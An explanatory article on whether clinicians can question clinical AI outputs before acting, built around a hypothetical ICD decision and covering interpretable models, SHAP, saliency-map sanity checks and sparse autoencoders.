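# The limits of explaining clinical AI, and whether clinicians must be able to question its reasoning before acting

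## The decision a clinician faces when an AI system gives an output

Clinical AI systems learn patterns from the records, scans or notes of past patients and apply them to new ones. Doctors use them to estimate risks, read images and, more recently, draft recommendations. For many of these systems, nobody, including the developer, can fully explain how a particular result came about. A clinician who acts on the result is still responsible for that decision. Doctors, engineers, ethicists and regulators disagree about whether the clinician must be able to question the system's reasoning before acting, and about what "questioning" would involve.

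A hypothetical 66-year-old man had a heart attack four months ago and still gets short of breath on the stairs, despite taking the recommended drugs. An ultrasound scan shows that his left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out per beat, is 33%, whereas a healthy heart pumps out more than half. His cardiologist has to decide whether to recommend an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD), a device that detects dangerous heart rhythms and stops them with a shock. He qualifies for one under European guidelines, but the hospital's AI system puts his risk of sudden death over the next three years at 1%, which is low for a man in his condition. The cardiologist can override the system and recommend the ICD, or rely on its estimate and leave him without the device's protection.

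### Why the guideline threshold selects badly

Sudden cardiac death is an unexpected death caused by a heart problem, most often a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. It accounts for 10% to 20% of all deaths in Europe, according to *Economic evaluation protocol for the PRevention Of sudden cardiac death*, and coronary artery disease underlies about three quarters of cases.

Two trials around the turn of the century made the ICD a routine preventive treatment. According to *Impact of Shocks on Mortality in Patients with Ischemic or Dilated Cardiomyopathy*, MADIT II enrolled patients with an LVEF of 30% or less after a heart attack, and SCD-HeFT enrolled patients with heart failure and an LVEF of 35% or less. In both, more patients survived with an ICD than with drugs alone. The guideline threshold, an LVEF of 35% or less, comes from those entry limits. The device can also cause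 harm. *Cost-effectiveness of implantable cardioverter-defibrillators for primary prevention in heart failure*, a Japanese modelling study, uses a death rate about 31% lower with an ICD, taken from the pooled trials, and yearly rates of 0.69% for hospital admission with an infection, 0.74% for failure of the wire to the heart and 0.9% for unnecessary shocks.

The threshold does identify people at higher risk. *Sudden cardiac death after myocardial infarction* (Peek, Hindricks and colleagues, 2024) pooled 20 data sets covering 140,204 patients, nearly all after a heart attack. Among those without an ICD, 3.4% of the patients at or below 35% died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest within three years, compared with 0.9% of the patients above it. But the group above 35% was more than four times as large, so more of the events (1,567 against 1,193, over a somewhat longer follow-up) occurred in patients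 whom a rule based on the threshold would miss.

Within each group, LVEF was close to useless for telling patients apart. Peek and colleagues measured this with the c-statistic, roughly the chance that a model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients has the event first. LVEF scored between 0.50 and 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. A reading of 33% rather than 25% therefore gives a clinician very little information about this man's risk, although, as the researchers point out, the result does not show that LVEF is worthless across its whole range.

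It is unclear how many ICD recipients ever need the device. In *Contemporary trends and outcomes in European ICD recipients*, 26.4% of 2,184 patients received appropriate therapy (treatment by the device for a genuinely dangerous rhythm) within five years, and the share fell from 35.7% for devices implanted in 2002–05 to 20.2% for those implanted in 2014–17. Those patients included people who had already survived such a rhythm. *Temporal trends in the primary prevention of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator selection* followed only preventive implants and found that the rate of therapy halved after 2017 among patients with coronary disease. However, *Appropriate ICD Therapies in Primary Prevention* cites an analysis by Curtis and colleagues in which nearly half of recipients had received appropriate therapy by ten years, with no sign of decline. The claim that few recipients ever need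 the device is therefore too strong when applied to its whole life, though most receive no appropriate therapy within five years. Some treated rhythms would also have stopped without help, so not every treatment saves a life.

Raising the threshold has not fixed the problem so far. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported the CMR GUIDE trial, in which 353 patients with an LVEF of 36% to 50% and scarred heart muscle received either an ICD or a device that only records the rhythm. Sudden death or a dangerous rhythm occurred in 7.8% of the ICD group and 9.2% of the recorder group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sudden death alone was less common with the ICD (1.7% against 5.8%), but that is only about three deaths against ten, even over a median follow-up of 6.3 years (American College of Cardiology, *CMR GUIDE*, 2026).

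Lindinger, Schiermeier and colleagues, in *Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, describe the outcome as a mismatch between the people who receive an ICD and the people most likely to benefit. A better predictor would be very useful, and the European PROFID project tried to find one, partly with AI, but did not succeed. Within that project, Peek and colleagues gave many more facts about each patient to their models, which included a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). On data the models had not seen, the c-statistics stayed close to 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss. Adding measurements of scar from heart scans helped little, although only 2,076 patients had them. The 1% on the cardiologist's screen therefore does not represent the output of any proven model. A model that predicts no better than chance would still print a figure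 for every patient, and software could still attach plausible reasons to it.

PROFID's investigators are now running a trial, PROFID EHRA, to test whether patients like this man need an ICD. It compares drugs alone with drugs plus an ICD in 3,595 people, and its registration, *Prevention Of Sudden Cardiac Death After Myocardial Infarction by Defibrillator Implantation*, lists an estimated completion date of April 2027. Until then, the cardiologist must decide using a crude rule and whatever information the AI system adds.

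### What appears on the screen

An output is whatever the system gives the clinician, and it comes in three main shapes.

A risk score is a number, such as the 1% above, and it looks the same whether it comes from an interpretable model or a black box. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read the whole calculation, which might add up points for age and kidney function. A black box is a system whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because it is too complex or because the company keeps it secret.

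An image classifier returns a label, sometimes with part of the picture marked. Given a magnetic resonance scan of the heart, it might return "scar present" and colour the suspected area. The label sounds like a radiologist's finding, but it may be based on something unrelated to disease. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes chest-image models for COVID-19 that relied on features such as the letter "R" beside the right-hand edge of the X-ray.

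Given the man's clinic letters, a language model might write that an ICD can wait because his heart function may still recover, and add three sentences of justification. Of the three outputs, this one reads most like advice from a colleague, and it includes reasons without anyone asking. Abgrall and colleagues count language models among the hardest systems to explain reliably because the models are very complex, outsiders have little access to the workings of commercial ones, and there are no clear benchmarks for judging the explanations.

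### Four ways to question an output

Interrogating an output means examining the reasons for it and disputing them before acting. This covers at least four activities that require very different things of a system, though guidelines and articles often treat them as one.

The least demanding is to inspect the inputs and the stated limits. The cardiologist checks the values the system used and finds that it took the man's LVEF from his discharge scan four months ago and ignored the recent one. LVEF often changes in the months after a diagnosis. In *The impact of wearable cardioverter-defibrillator use on long-term decision for implantation*, a small study at one hospital, 44 of 120 patients who began with an LVEF at or below 35% had one above 35% after 90 days. She can also check whether the model suits him. Peek and colleagues left out patients with inherited rhythm disorders, so a model built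 on their data could not be relied on for a man who has one. Abgrall and colleagues list what clinicians should know about any model they use, including its purpose, its target population, its main variables and the conditions in which its accuracy drops. None of this requires anyone to explain the model's reasoning, so even a complete black box can pass if the supplier documents it properly.

Seeing the reasons for this particular output is a further step. With a points score, the cardiologist can see how the points add up. With a black box, she depends on a post hoc explanation, an account that a separate method produces after the model has run. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input raised or lowered the result. Her screen might show that good kidney function and the absence of diabetes lowered the man's risk while his LVEF raised it. Such a list can reveal that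 a model relies on something that makes no clinical sense. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. A doctor who saw that among the reasons would have grounds to doubt the prediction. But a post hoc explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not report what actually drove the output. Explainability, in the sense that matters to a clinician, requires that someone can tell her why the system gave the output and that the account is both true and understandable.

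She can also change an input and see whether the output changes. If she enters an LVEF of 25% in place of 33% and the risk stays at 1%, the model is making almost no use of LVEF for a patient like him, even if an explanation lists it as important. She can do this even when the model is secret, provided the screen lets her edit the values. With an image she would cover part of the scan, and with a language model she would reword the letter. These tests show how the model responds to its inputs, not how a change in treatment would affect the patient. Suppose she deletes his diuretic (a drug that drains excess fluid) from the list and the risk falls. Stopping the drug would not make him any safer, because the model could easily be treating it as a mark of a weak heart. In the data of Peek and colleagues, among patients without an ICD, 52% of those with an LVEF at or below 35% took diuretics,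 against 22% of those above it.

The most demanding form of questioning is to ask for reasons and dispute them. The cardiologist tells the system that the man's brother died suddenly at 40 and asks whether the recommendation still holds. This is close to what she would do with a colleague, and Abgrall et al. compare understanding a model's rationale to seeking a second opinion. Of the three kinds of system, only the language model allows this. A risk score has no place to enter an objection, so she would have to take any dispute to the supplier or another doctor. If the language model changes its recommendation, she can't tell from one exchange whether the new fact changed it or merely her objection.

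### What the hospital can examine and what the clinician can

A hospital can question an AI system for months before adopting it, using statisticians and thousands of old records, while a cardiologist who gets an output from it has one patient and perhaps twenty minutes to question it.

| Form of interrogation | The hospital, before adoption | The clinician, with one patient |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting inputs and limits | Which patients the developers used; what happens when values are missing | Whether the LVEF is recent; whether this man falls within the stated limits |
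| Seeing reasons for the output | Whether the explanations are faithful across many cases | Whether the listed reasons fit what she knows about him |
| Changing an input | How outputs shift across thousands of records | One or two changes, if the screen allows them |
| Asking and disputing | Whether answers hold up under rewording and baseless objections | Whether the reply deals with a fact missing from the record |

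Checking a system's accuracy is almost entirely the hospital's job. Evidence of accuracy comes from validation, which tests the system on patients it was not built on, and from local validation, which tests it on the hospital's own patients. The cardiologist cannot do this at the bedside. If the man dies suddenly next year, the 1% estimate may still have been correct, since one in a hundred such patients would. Even a hospital may struggle, because at the rate Peek and colleagues found, 300 patients like him would have about ten events in three years, which is little evidence for judging any model. Relying on results from elsewhere is also risky, because the accuracy of Peek and colleagues' models varied widely between data sets.

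However, only the clinician is likely to notice the old scan and the dead brother. A system can pass every check before adoption and still be wrong about a particular patient. One hospital's AI tool misclassified its first patient. A clinician may also miss the error precisely because the system gave a number. This tendency to accept an output when other evidence should have prompted doubt is known as automation bias.

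Abgrall and colleagues give arguments for and against requiring explanations. One argument in favour is that it is hard to take responsibility for a decision one does not understand. Patients at risk of sudden cardiac death, interviewed for the PROFID project, likewise said it was the doctor's job to judge what an AI system recommends. The argument against is that using a system that consistently outperforms clinicians might be justified without any explanation, as long as the clinician can independently confirm that it is right. That condition is reasonable for a label on a scan, since a second reader can check it the same afternoon. But it cannot be met for the man with the 1% risk, because nobody can confirm a three-year forecast on the day of the decision. The cardiologist can check what went into the figure, perhaps probe it, and ask what the hospital found before it bought the system.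 Which of the four forms of interrogation, if any, must be available to her before she acts on the figure?

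## Finding out how far a system can be explained

A clinician can question only what a system makes available, and that varies a great deal between the models a single hospital might use in caring for the man with the LVEF of 33%.

### One patient, three models

Suppose the hospital uses a points score for sudden death. It gives one point for an LVEF of 35% or less, one for an age over 65 and one for poor kidney function, and a printed table gives the risk for each total. The man has good kidneys, so he scores two. His cardiologist can read every step and can see what the score leaves out, such as the brother who died at 40. Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that physicians have written hundreds of such scores by hand and that software can now derive them from data. One program, RiskSLIM, searches for the whole-number points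 between −10 and 10 that predict best, with a penalty for each added item to keep the list short enough to read.

The same facts could also be given to a random forest, the kind of model that Peek and colleagues tried in PROFID. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions (is the LVEF below 30%? is he over 70?) that ends in a risk, and a single small tree is as easy to read as a points score. A forest contains hundreds of trees, each built on a different random sample of patients, and averages their results. The cardiologist could print any one tree and trace the man's path through it. But LVEF will appear in many places across the forest, at different cut-offs and after different earlier questions, so she cannot look up in any one place how a reading of 33% affected his result.

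The man is short of breath, so he also has a chest X-ray. A classifier like the one Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built in *CXR-LanIC* might read it. That classifier takes in the X-ray as a grid of brightness values. BiomedCLIP, a large neural network trained on 15 million pairs of images and text from biomedical papers, converts the grid into a list of 512 numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Three more layers convert those numbers into a probability for each of five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. A person can look at the X-ray and read the five probabilities, and anyone with the files can print all the numbers in between. But those numbers have no labels, so if the 301st of the 512 is 0.7 for this man, nobody can say what it measures.

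### What stands in the way

Some opacity comes from secrecy rather than mathematics, and disclosure would remove it completely. Rudin's example is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it. Disclosing the X-ray network would help little, because the cardiologist would receive a very long file of numbers.

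Those numbers are the model's parameters, the values that training adjusts, and a deep network has millions of them. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle about seven items at once. Even so, size alone doesn't always make a model hard to explain. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model with more than 4,000 terms that predicts which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days. Nobody would read all the terms, but the software can sort them by how much risk each adds for a given patient. For one patient with a predicted 93% chance of readmission, the top of the list was a history of 40 hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. This works because each term means something by itself and the model simply adds the terms together.

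In a neural network, the terms have no such separate meanings. Each unit in the network holds one number, but that number usually doesn't stand for one thing, such as fluid around the lung. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) explain why in *MedSAE*. Networks seem to learn more features than they have units, so several features have to share the same units, which is known as superposition. A single unit might respond a little to fluid, pacemaker wires and the patient's position, so someone reading the units one at a time can't tell these features apart.

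Inputs also interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of another. In the pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues studied, cancer raised the predicted risk most in the youngest patients, while among patients without cancer the risk rose with age. A coloured grid can show such a pair. But 46 facts about a patient make 1,035 possible pairs and 15,180 groups of three. Caruana and colleagues kept ten pairs and no larger groups. A forest or a deep network has no such limit and can combine, say, nine inputs at once, which is too many to show in a readable chart.

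Some patterns have no clinical name even when a developer can isolate them. Abgrall and colleagues describe the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial product that forecasts low blood pressure during surgery from the shape of the pressure wave in an artery. Its developers selected the variables from millions of candidates, and there is no simple physiological explanation for the result. A complete and truthful explanation of one warning would list features of the wave that anaesthetists have no words for.

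Even a doctor who can read everything in a model may not find the kind of reason she wants, because the model may rely on something that is correlated with the outcome but doesn't cause it, as with the man's diuretic. The best-known example in medicine involves a model that people could read.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients their AUC, which is the same as the c-statistic for a yes-or-no outcome, was 0.86. The AUC for logistic regression, a standard method that uses a weighted sum of facts about the patient, was 0.77. The project also tried a less accurate method that produced rules people could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with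 a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

Every doctor on the project knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Yet in the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. The records did not show what would have happened without that care. A model that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home would have taken away the treatment that made these patients look safe.

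The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They could have corrected this, for instance by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else they had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women with pneumonia, who may also receive unusually aggressive treatment. A network might have learned to keep them out of hospital too. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression, in which they could correct the asthma problem by changing one weight.

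Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died. Their model draws a curve for each fact, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and adds a few grids for pairs:

score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. The asthma term came out below zero again, and an expert could set it to zero or redraw it above zero without changing the rest of the model. The curves also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons. Nobody had noticed these two effects in the 1990s. The heart-rate curve looked so odd that the researchers checked the data and found a rate of zero for 91% of patients, because the records used zero to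 mean "normal" or "not measured".

The readable model showed the rule, but someone who knew where hospitals sent asthmatic patients had to explain its cause. Redrawing the curve also takes judgement, because the data cannot show how high it should go. Reviewers notice rules that conflict with what they already know, so they would probably have missed a false rule that sounded sensible.

Readability cost nothing in accuracy on these data, as the AUCs show:

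| Model | Can a person read it? | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| One curve per fact | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves plus selected pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The table also shows that five quite different models perform almost equally well on pneumonia. Suppose two such models both put the man's risk of sudden death at 1%, one mainly because his kidneys are good and the other mainly because he has no diabetes. Each explanation could be perfectly faithful to its model, but the cardiologist would see only the one for the model the developer happened to choose. Caruana and colleagues warn that even their curves would change if someone added or removed a fact and retrained the model.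 So a listed reason, though good evidence about the model, is much weaker evidence about the patient.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same observation. She calls all the models whose accuracy is close to the best the "Rashomon set". If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. There is then no good reason to use a black box for a decision that could ruin someone's life.

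Most of her evidence comes from data in tables. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained more from reading the results, which let them find and correct mistakes in the data.

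Rudin also has practical objections to black boxes. If a form has 130 factors to type in and 1% of entries are wrong, more than half of the forms will contain at least one mistake. Doctors and judges often have information that the model lacks, and a black box gives them no way to work out how far to adjust for it. The cardiologist knows that the points score has not counted family history, such as the brother's death, but a black box might already have counted it through some related fact. She also argues that an explanation added afterwards can never match the original model everywhere, because if it did, the hospital could use the explanation instead. Researchers can test how badly such explanations fail in practice.

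She suggests a rule that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well. A milder version would only require suppliers to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This seems hard to object to, since it would take some of the supplier's analysts' time and would show the hospital how much accuracy, if any, it gains from using a black box.

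Rudin's argument is well supported for risk scores. PROFID's random forest, for example, gained nothing from its complexity. The pneumonia results support her argument less clearly. The neural networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by 0.09 on one of the two pneumonia data sets. Caruana and colleagues tested their readable model only on the other, where the gap had been about 0.02, so they do not show whether it would have closed the larger gap as well.

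Images are harder because one pixel of an X-ray means nothing on its own, so a points score for pixels would be absurd. Rudin's claim is about data "with meaningful features", and she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains with images. She proposes a network that classifies by comparison. During training, it picks out typical parts of the pictures, such as the head of a certain kind of sparrow. It labels a new picture by finding the parts that most resemble those examples and adding up the resemblances. These comparisons are the actual calculation, and such networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from.

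A radiologist could use a system that shows her the example it matched to a scan, since she could see whether that example was a patch of diseased lung or the edge of a cable. But the network's deep layers still compute the resemblance, so she would not know whether two patches matched in texture, brightness or something she could not see. Text adds another difficulty, because the word "scar" in a clinic letter means the opposite after "no sign of". Rudin's three technical challenges cover logical rules, points scores and pictures, but not text. The reasons a language model writes out need separate testing.

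### What the MAARS model explains

MAARS, which a team at Johns Hopkins University published in 2025, addresses a problem close to the cardiologist's. It predicts sudden death from dangerous heart rhythms in people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited heart muscle disease that affects one in 200 to 500 people. According to heise online's *Predicting cardiac arrest*, it combines health records and heart test results with MRI scans taken after a contrast injection that makes scar tissue visible. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, processes the scans.

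The university's press release, reprinted as Healthcare in Europe's *Predicting sudden cardiac arrest with MAARS*, describes the model as 89% accurate and the clinical guidelines as right about half the time. Natalia Trayanova, the senior author, calls the guidelines "not much better than throwing dice". A later review, *From Molecules to Machines*, gives the 0.89 as an AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it does not mean that MAARS is right about 89% of patients. The AUC fell to 0.81 in patients from outside Johns Hopkins, although Diagnostics World News (2025) reported that the team had expected performance to fall in a new place and had been proved wrong. An AUC of 0.81 would still be far better than the guidelines. Both figures are based on fewer than 840 patients at two centres, few of whom died suddenly.

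The press release also says that the model "can describe why patients are high risk". In practice, according to heise online, the doctor gets a ranking of the patient's risk factors, such as the extent of scarring, by Shapley values (the quantities that SHAP estimates), and a heat map that colours the parts of the scan that most influenced the prediction. EMJ's *New AI Model Improves Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction* also mentions findings about the whole group, including a higher risk in patients whose diseased muscle does not block the flow of blood.

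All of these explanations are post hoc, and they explain least about the scans, where the model is supposed to add most. Trayanova attributes the model's advantage to "hidden information" in the scans that doctors do not normally use. A heat map can show where that information lies, but not which features of the scar there matter. The code is public, so secrecy does not cause this limit. The cardiologist also could not use MAARS for the man with the 1% risk, because his heart disease has a different cause. *Arrhythmic Risk Stratification in Non-Ischaemic Cardiomyopathy*, another review, notes that the team has developed and validated the model only for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy.

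### Breaking a model into readable features

Several research groups are now trying to undo superposition, mostly with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a finished model. It turns a list of, say, 512 numbers into a far longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then uses that list to approximate the original. Training penalises errors in the approximation and, in the basic design, using too many nonzero entries. If this works, each entry represents one thing that a person can recognise.

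Renzulli and colleagues did this to MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. Their long list had 8,192 entries, of which about 16 were active for a typical image, and it reproduced 98% of the variation in MedCLIP's numbers. They then showed another AI model, MedGemma, the X-rays that activated an entry most strongly and asked it to name the entry. To test the name, they checked whether MedGemma could use it to pick out other X-rays that activated the same entry. Only 21 distinct names allowed it to do this with more than 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. MedCLIP's own units produced only two such names. Some of the names would make sense to a radiologist, such as fluid in the lungs with an enlarged heart. Another combines lung disease with the presence of several tubes in large veins, so that entry may reflect how sick the patient was rather than one disease.

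In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of analysis on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. They could still reproduce up to 91.5% of the variation in its internal numbers. Reproducing a model's numbers accurately is therefore almost no evidence that anyone understands them, which makes the gap between 98% and 21 names less surprising.

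Wesp and colleagues also used a better measure of the readable features, testing how well they could replace a model's internal numbers in recognising anatomy. They worked with 909,873 CT and MRI images. With all its internal numbers, a medical model called BiomedParse reached an AUC of 0.907. Ten readable features kept 87.8% of that, or about 0.80. This percentage makes the method look better than it is, because random guessing already scores 0.5. The ten features kept about 73% of BiomedParse's improvement over chance, and about 61% for DINOv3, a general-purpose model. The features also had fairly clear names. For the 100 most coherent ones from each model, an AI judge picked the right description out of five in 70 cases for BiomedParse and 83 for DINOv3. No clinician checked the names, and the images showed only normal anatomy, so these figures do not cover disease.

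Tang and colleagues did try to explain predictions of disease. They searched their own X-ray classifier for recurring patterns, starting with 1.5 million candidates and keeping about 5,000, including 800 related to the heart and 500 that were faults in the image. A simple weighted sum of 20 to 50 patterns then predicts each of the five findings. The original classifier was right 88% of the time on average. The researchers claim "competitive" accuracy for the readable version but give no figure.

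A more serious problem with their design is that they found the patterns using the radiologist's written report as well as the image, including the section of the report from which they took the correct answers. Some patterns may therefore reflect the radiologist's wording more than anything visible on the X-ray, and when the man's X-ray is new, it has no report yet. The patterns also have no names, and radiologists have not yet done the planned review. If his cardiologist had this system today, she would get a list of numbered patterns, each with ten example X-rays and their reports, and would have to work out what each pattern's examples had in common.

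## Testing whether an explanation shows what the model did

A post hoc explanation can misrepresent how a model reached its prediction, even when the prediction is correct. A cardiologist can't tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful to the model, so someone has to test these methods before she relies on them.

### How the main methods work

In the simplest kind of heat map, software calculates the gradient for each pixel, which is how much the score for "enlarged heart" would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. It then colours the pixels with the largest effect. Gradient maps tend to be speckled, and there are several methods for cleaning them up. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with a little random noise added. Integrated Gradients starts from a blank image, turns it step by step into the real one and adds up the gradients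 along the way. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.

Grad-CAM, which many medical papers use, traces a prediction only partway back to the pixels. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* describes the method as taking the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer, a late stage that still preserves where things are in the image. By then the X-ray has been reduced to a coarse grid, so the software stretches the map to full size and lays it over the image, which produces soft blobs rather than outlines.

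For data in tables, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's record and runs the model on each to get a predicted risk. For the man with the 1% risk, one copy might have an LVEF of 31% and another a different age. LIME then fits a simple weighted sum to the predictions, giving more influence to the copies most like him, and presents the sum's weights as the explanation. The sum describes the model only for patients similar to him, and an analyst has to decide how similar they must be.

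A counterfactual is the smallest change to the record that would have changed the output, such as "with an LVEF of 28%, the system would have recommended an ICD". Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, showed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands several kinds of explanation. The clinicians found that counterfactuals took longer to understand but could be more informative. One objected that a counterfactual describes a different patient, and asked why that patient was chosen from endless possible ones. The choice depends on how the software measures the size of a change, and a mathematically small change may be clinically large.

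Concept methods start from a feature clinicians already have a name for, such as scar. Researchers collect scans with and without scar, look for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that separates the two groups, and check whether strengthening that pattern changes the output. Other methods retrieve examples of past patients whom the model treats as similar to the current one. Röber and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which clinicians found such examples less helpful, because their value depends on how "similar" is defined and patients who look alike can have very different outcomes.

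### What Shapley values hide

SHAP is probably the most popular method for data in tables. It borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the facts about the patient, and the winnings are the difference between his predicted risk and some baseline risk. The rule adds the facts one at a time, notes how far the risk moves as each one enters, and averages those movements over every possible order:

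φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is fact i's share, n is the number of facts, and the sum runs over every group S of facts that leaves out fact i. The term v(S) is the model's output when it has only the facts in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before fact i.

An invented model, A, predicts the risk of sudden death from two findings, low LVEF and scar on a heart scan. It predicts a risk of 5% with neither finding, 10% with low LVEF alone, 15% with scar alone and 40% with both. For a patient with both, the findings can be added in two orders. Adding low LVEF first raises the risk from 5% to 10%, which is 5 points. Adding it after scar raises the risk from 15% to 40%, which is 25 points, so its share is the average, 15 points. Scar adds 10 points when it is added first and 30 when it is added second, so its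 share is 20. The two shares add up to 35 points, the gap between 5% and 40%.

Nothing in this calculation is wrong, but it hides the most important thing about the model. Low LVEF alone adds 5 points and scar alone adds 10, so if the two effects simply added up, a patient with both would have a risk of 20%. Model A gives 40%. The other 20 points come from the combination, and the Shapley rule splits them equally, 10 to each finding. A second invented model, B, has no such interaction and produces the same display:

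| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither finding | 5% | 5% |
| Risk with low LVEF alone | 10% | 20% |
| Risk with scar alone | 15% | 25% |
| Risk with both | 40% | 40% |
| Shapley value for low LVEF | 15 points | 15 points |
| Shapley value for scar | 20 points | 20 points |

Suppose a radiologist rechecks the scan and decides that the "scar" was an image fault. The cardiologist sees "scar: +20" on her screen, subtracts it from 40% and gets 20%. That is correct for Model B, but the correct figure for Model A is 10%, which could easily change her advice about an ICD. She would be better off with a table of the four risks than with the two Shapley values. With 46 yes-or-no facts, however, a full table would have about 70 trillion entries, so some kind of summary is unavoidable.

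The shares also depend on the baseline. SHAP usually starts from the average prediction for a reference group, and a supplier might take that group from an ICD clinic, where nearly everyone has a low LVEF. If every reference patient has a low LVEF and no scar, Model A's baseline is 10%. LVEF then gets 0 points and scar gets 30, even though the patient and the model are the same. A cardiologist who saw the zero might conclude that the model doesn't use LVEF, when the patient's LVEF simply doesn't distinguish him from the reference group. A SHAP display that doesn't identify its reference group is therefore hard to interpret.

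### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, described a simple test for heat maps. They took trained image networks and replaced the parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, until nothing the networks had learned was left. At each step they made a new heat map and measured how closely it matched the original. If a map stays the same as the learned parameters are replaced, it can't be showing what the network learned.

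Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, failed for the same reason. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed. Results for Integrated Gradients were mixed. When the researchers took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the label, the map stopped matching the original almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers, but the bird in the photograph was still visible. The method multiplies the gradient by the image itself, so the bird's outline shows through regardless of what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues got similar pictures from an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model.

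In a second test, they shuffled the labels before training so that they had nothing to do with the pictures. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels and did no better than guessing on new pictures. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients changed, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the image. This would be like a hospital getting a convincing heat map of a CT scan from a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

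Later work has qualified these results. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) showed that modified versions of some methods react much more strongly to the scrambling. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures designed to contain more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation also passed on these. The choice of pictures may therefore explain part of the original failure. The paper still accepts that nobody should explain a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on that model. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) reasonably concludes that the scrambling test should not be the only test.

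A pass also does not prove that an explanation is accurate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A method that coloured exactly the areas the model ignored would pass too, because scrambling the model would change those areas.

The test has since become a routine check on new models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a recent type of image network and found little similarity between the maps before and after scrambling. A hospital could reasonably ask a supplier for this result. The test needs no new patients, but the supplier would have to run it because it requires access to the model's parameters.

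### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

Scrambling shows whether a heat map depends on the model, but not whether it points to the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) measured how well maps from seven methods located ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding on a set of chest X-rays, and the researchers used these outlines as the correct answer. Other radiologists independently outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree. The researchers also turned each heat map into an outline, and counted only X-rays on which the network had recognised the finding, so that the maps were not penalised for the network's mistakes.

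Grad-CAM did best of the seven, but its overlap with the correct outline was on average 26.6% worse than the radiologists'. On an easier test, which checked only whether the hottest point of the map fell inside the outline, it was 29.4% worse. It did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places at once. For lung lesions, such as a possible tumour, the overlap was 76.2% worse. But for consolidation, where fluid or pus fills part of the lung, its maps overlapped with the correct outline better than the second group of radiologists' outlines did.

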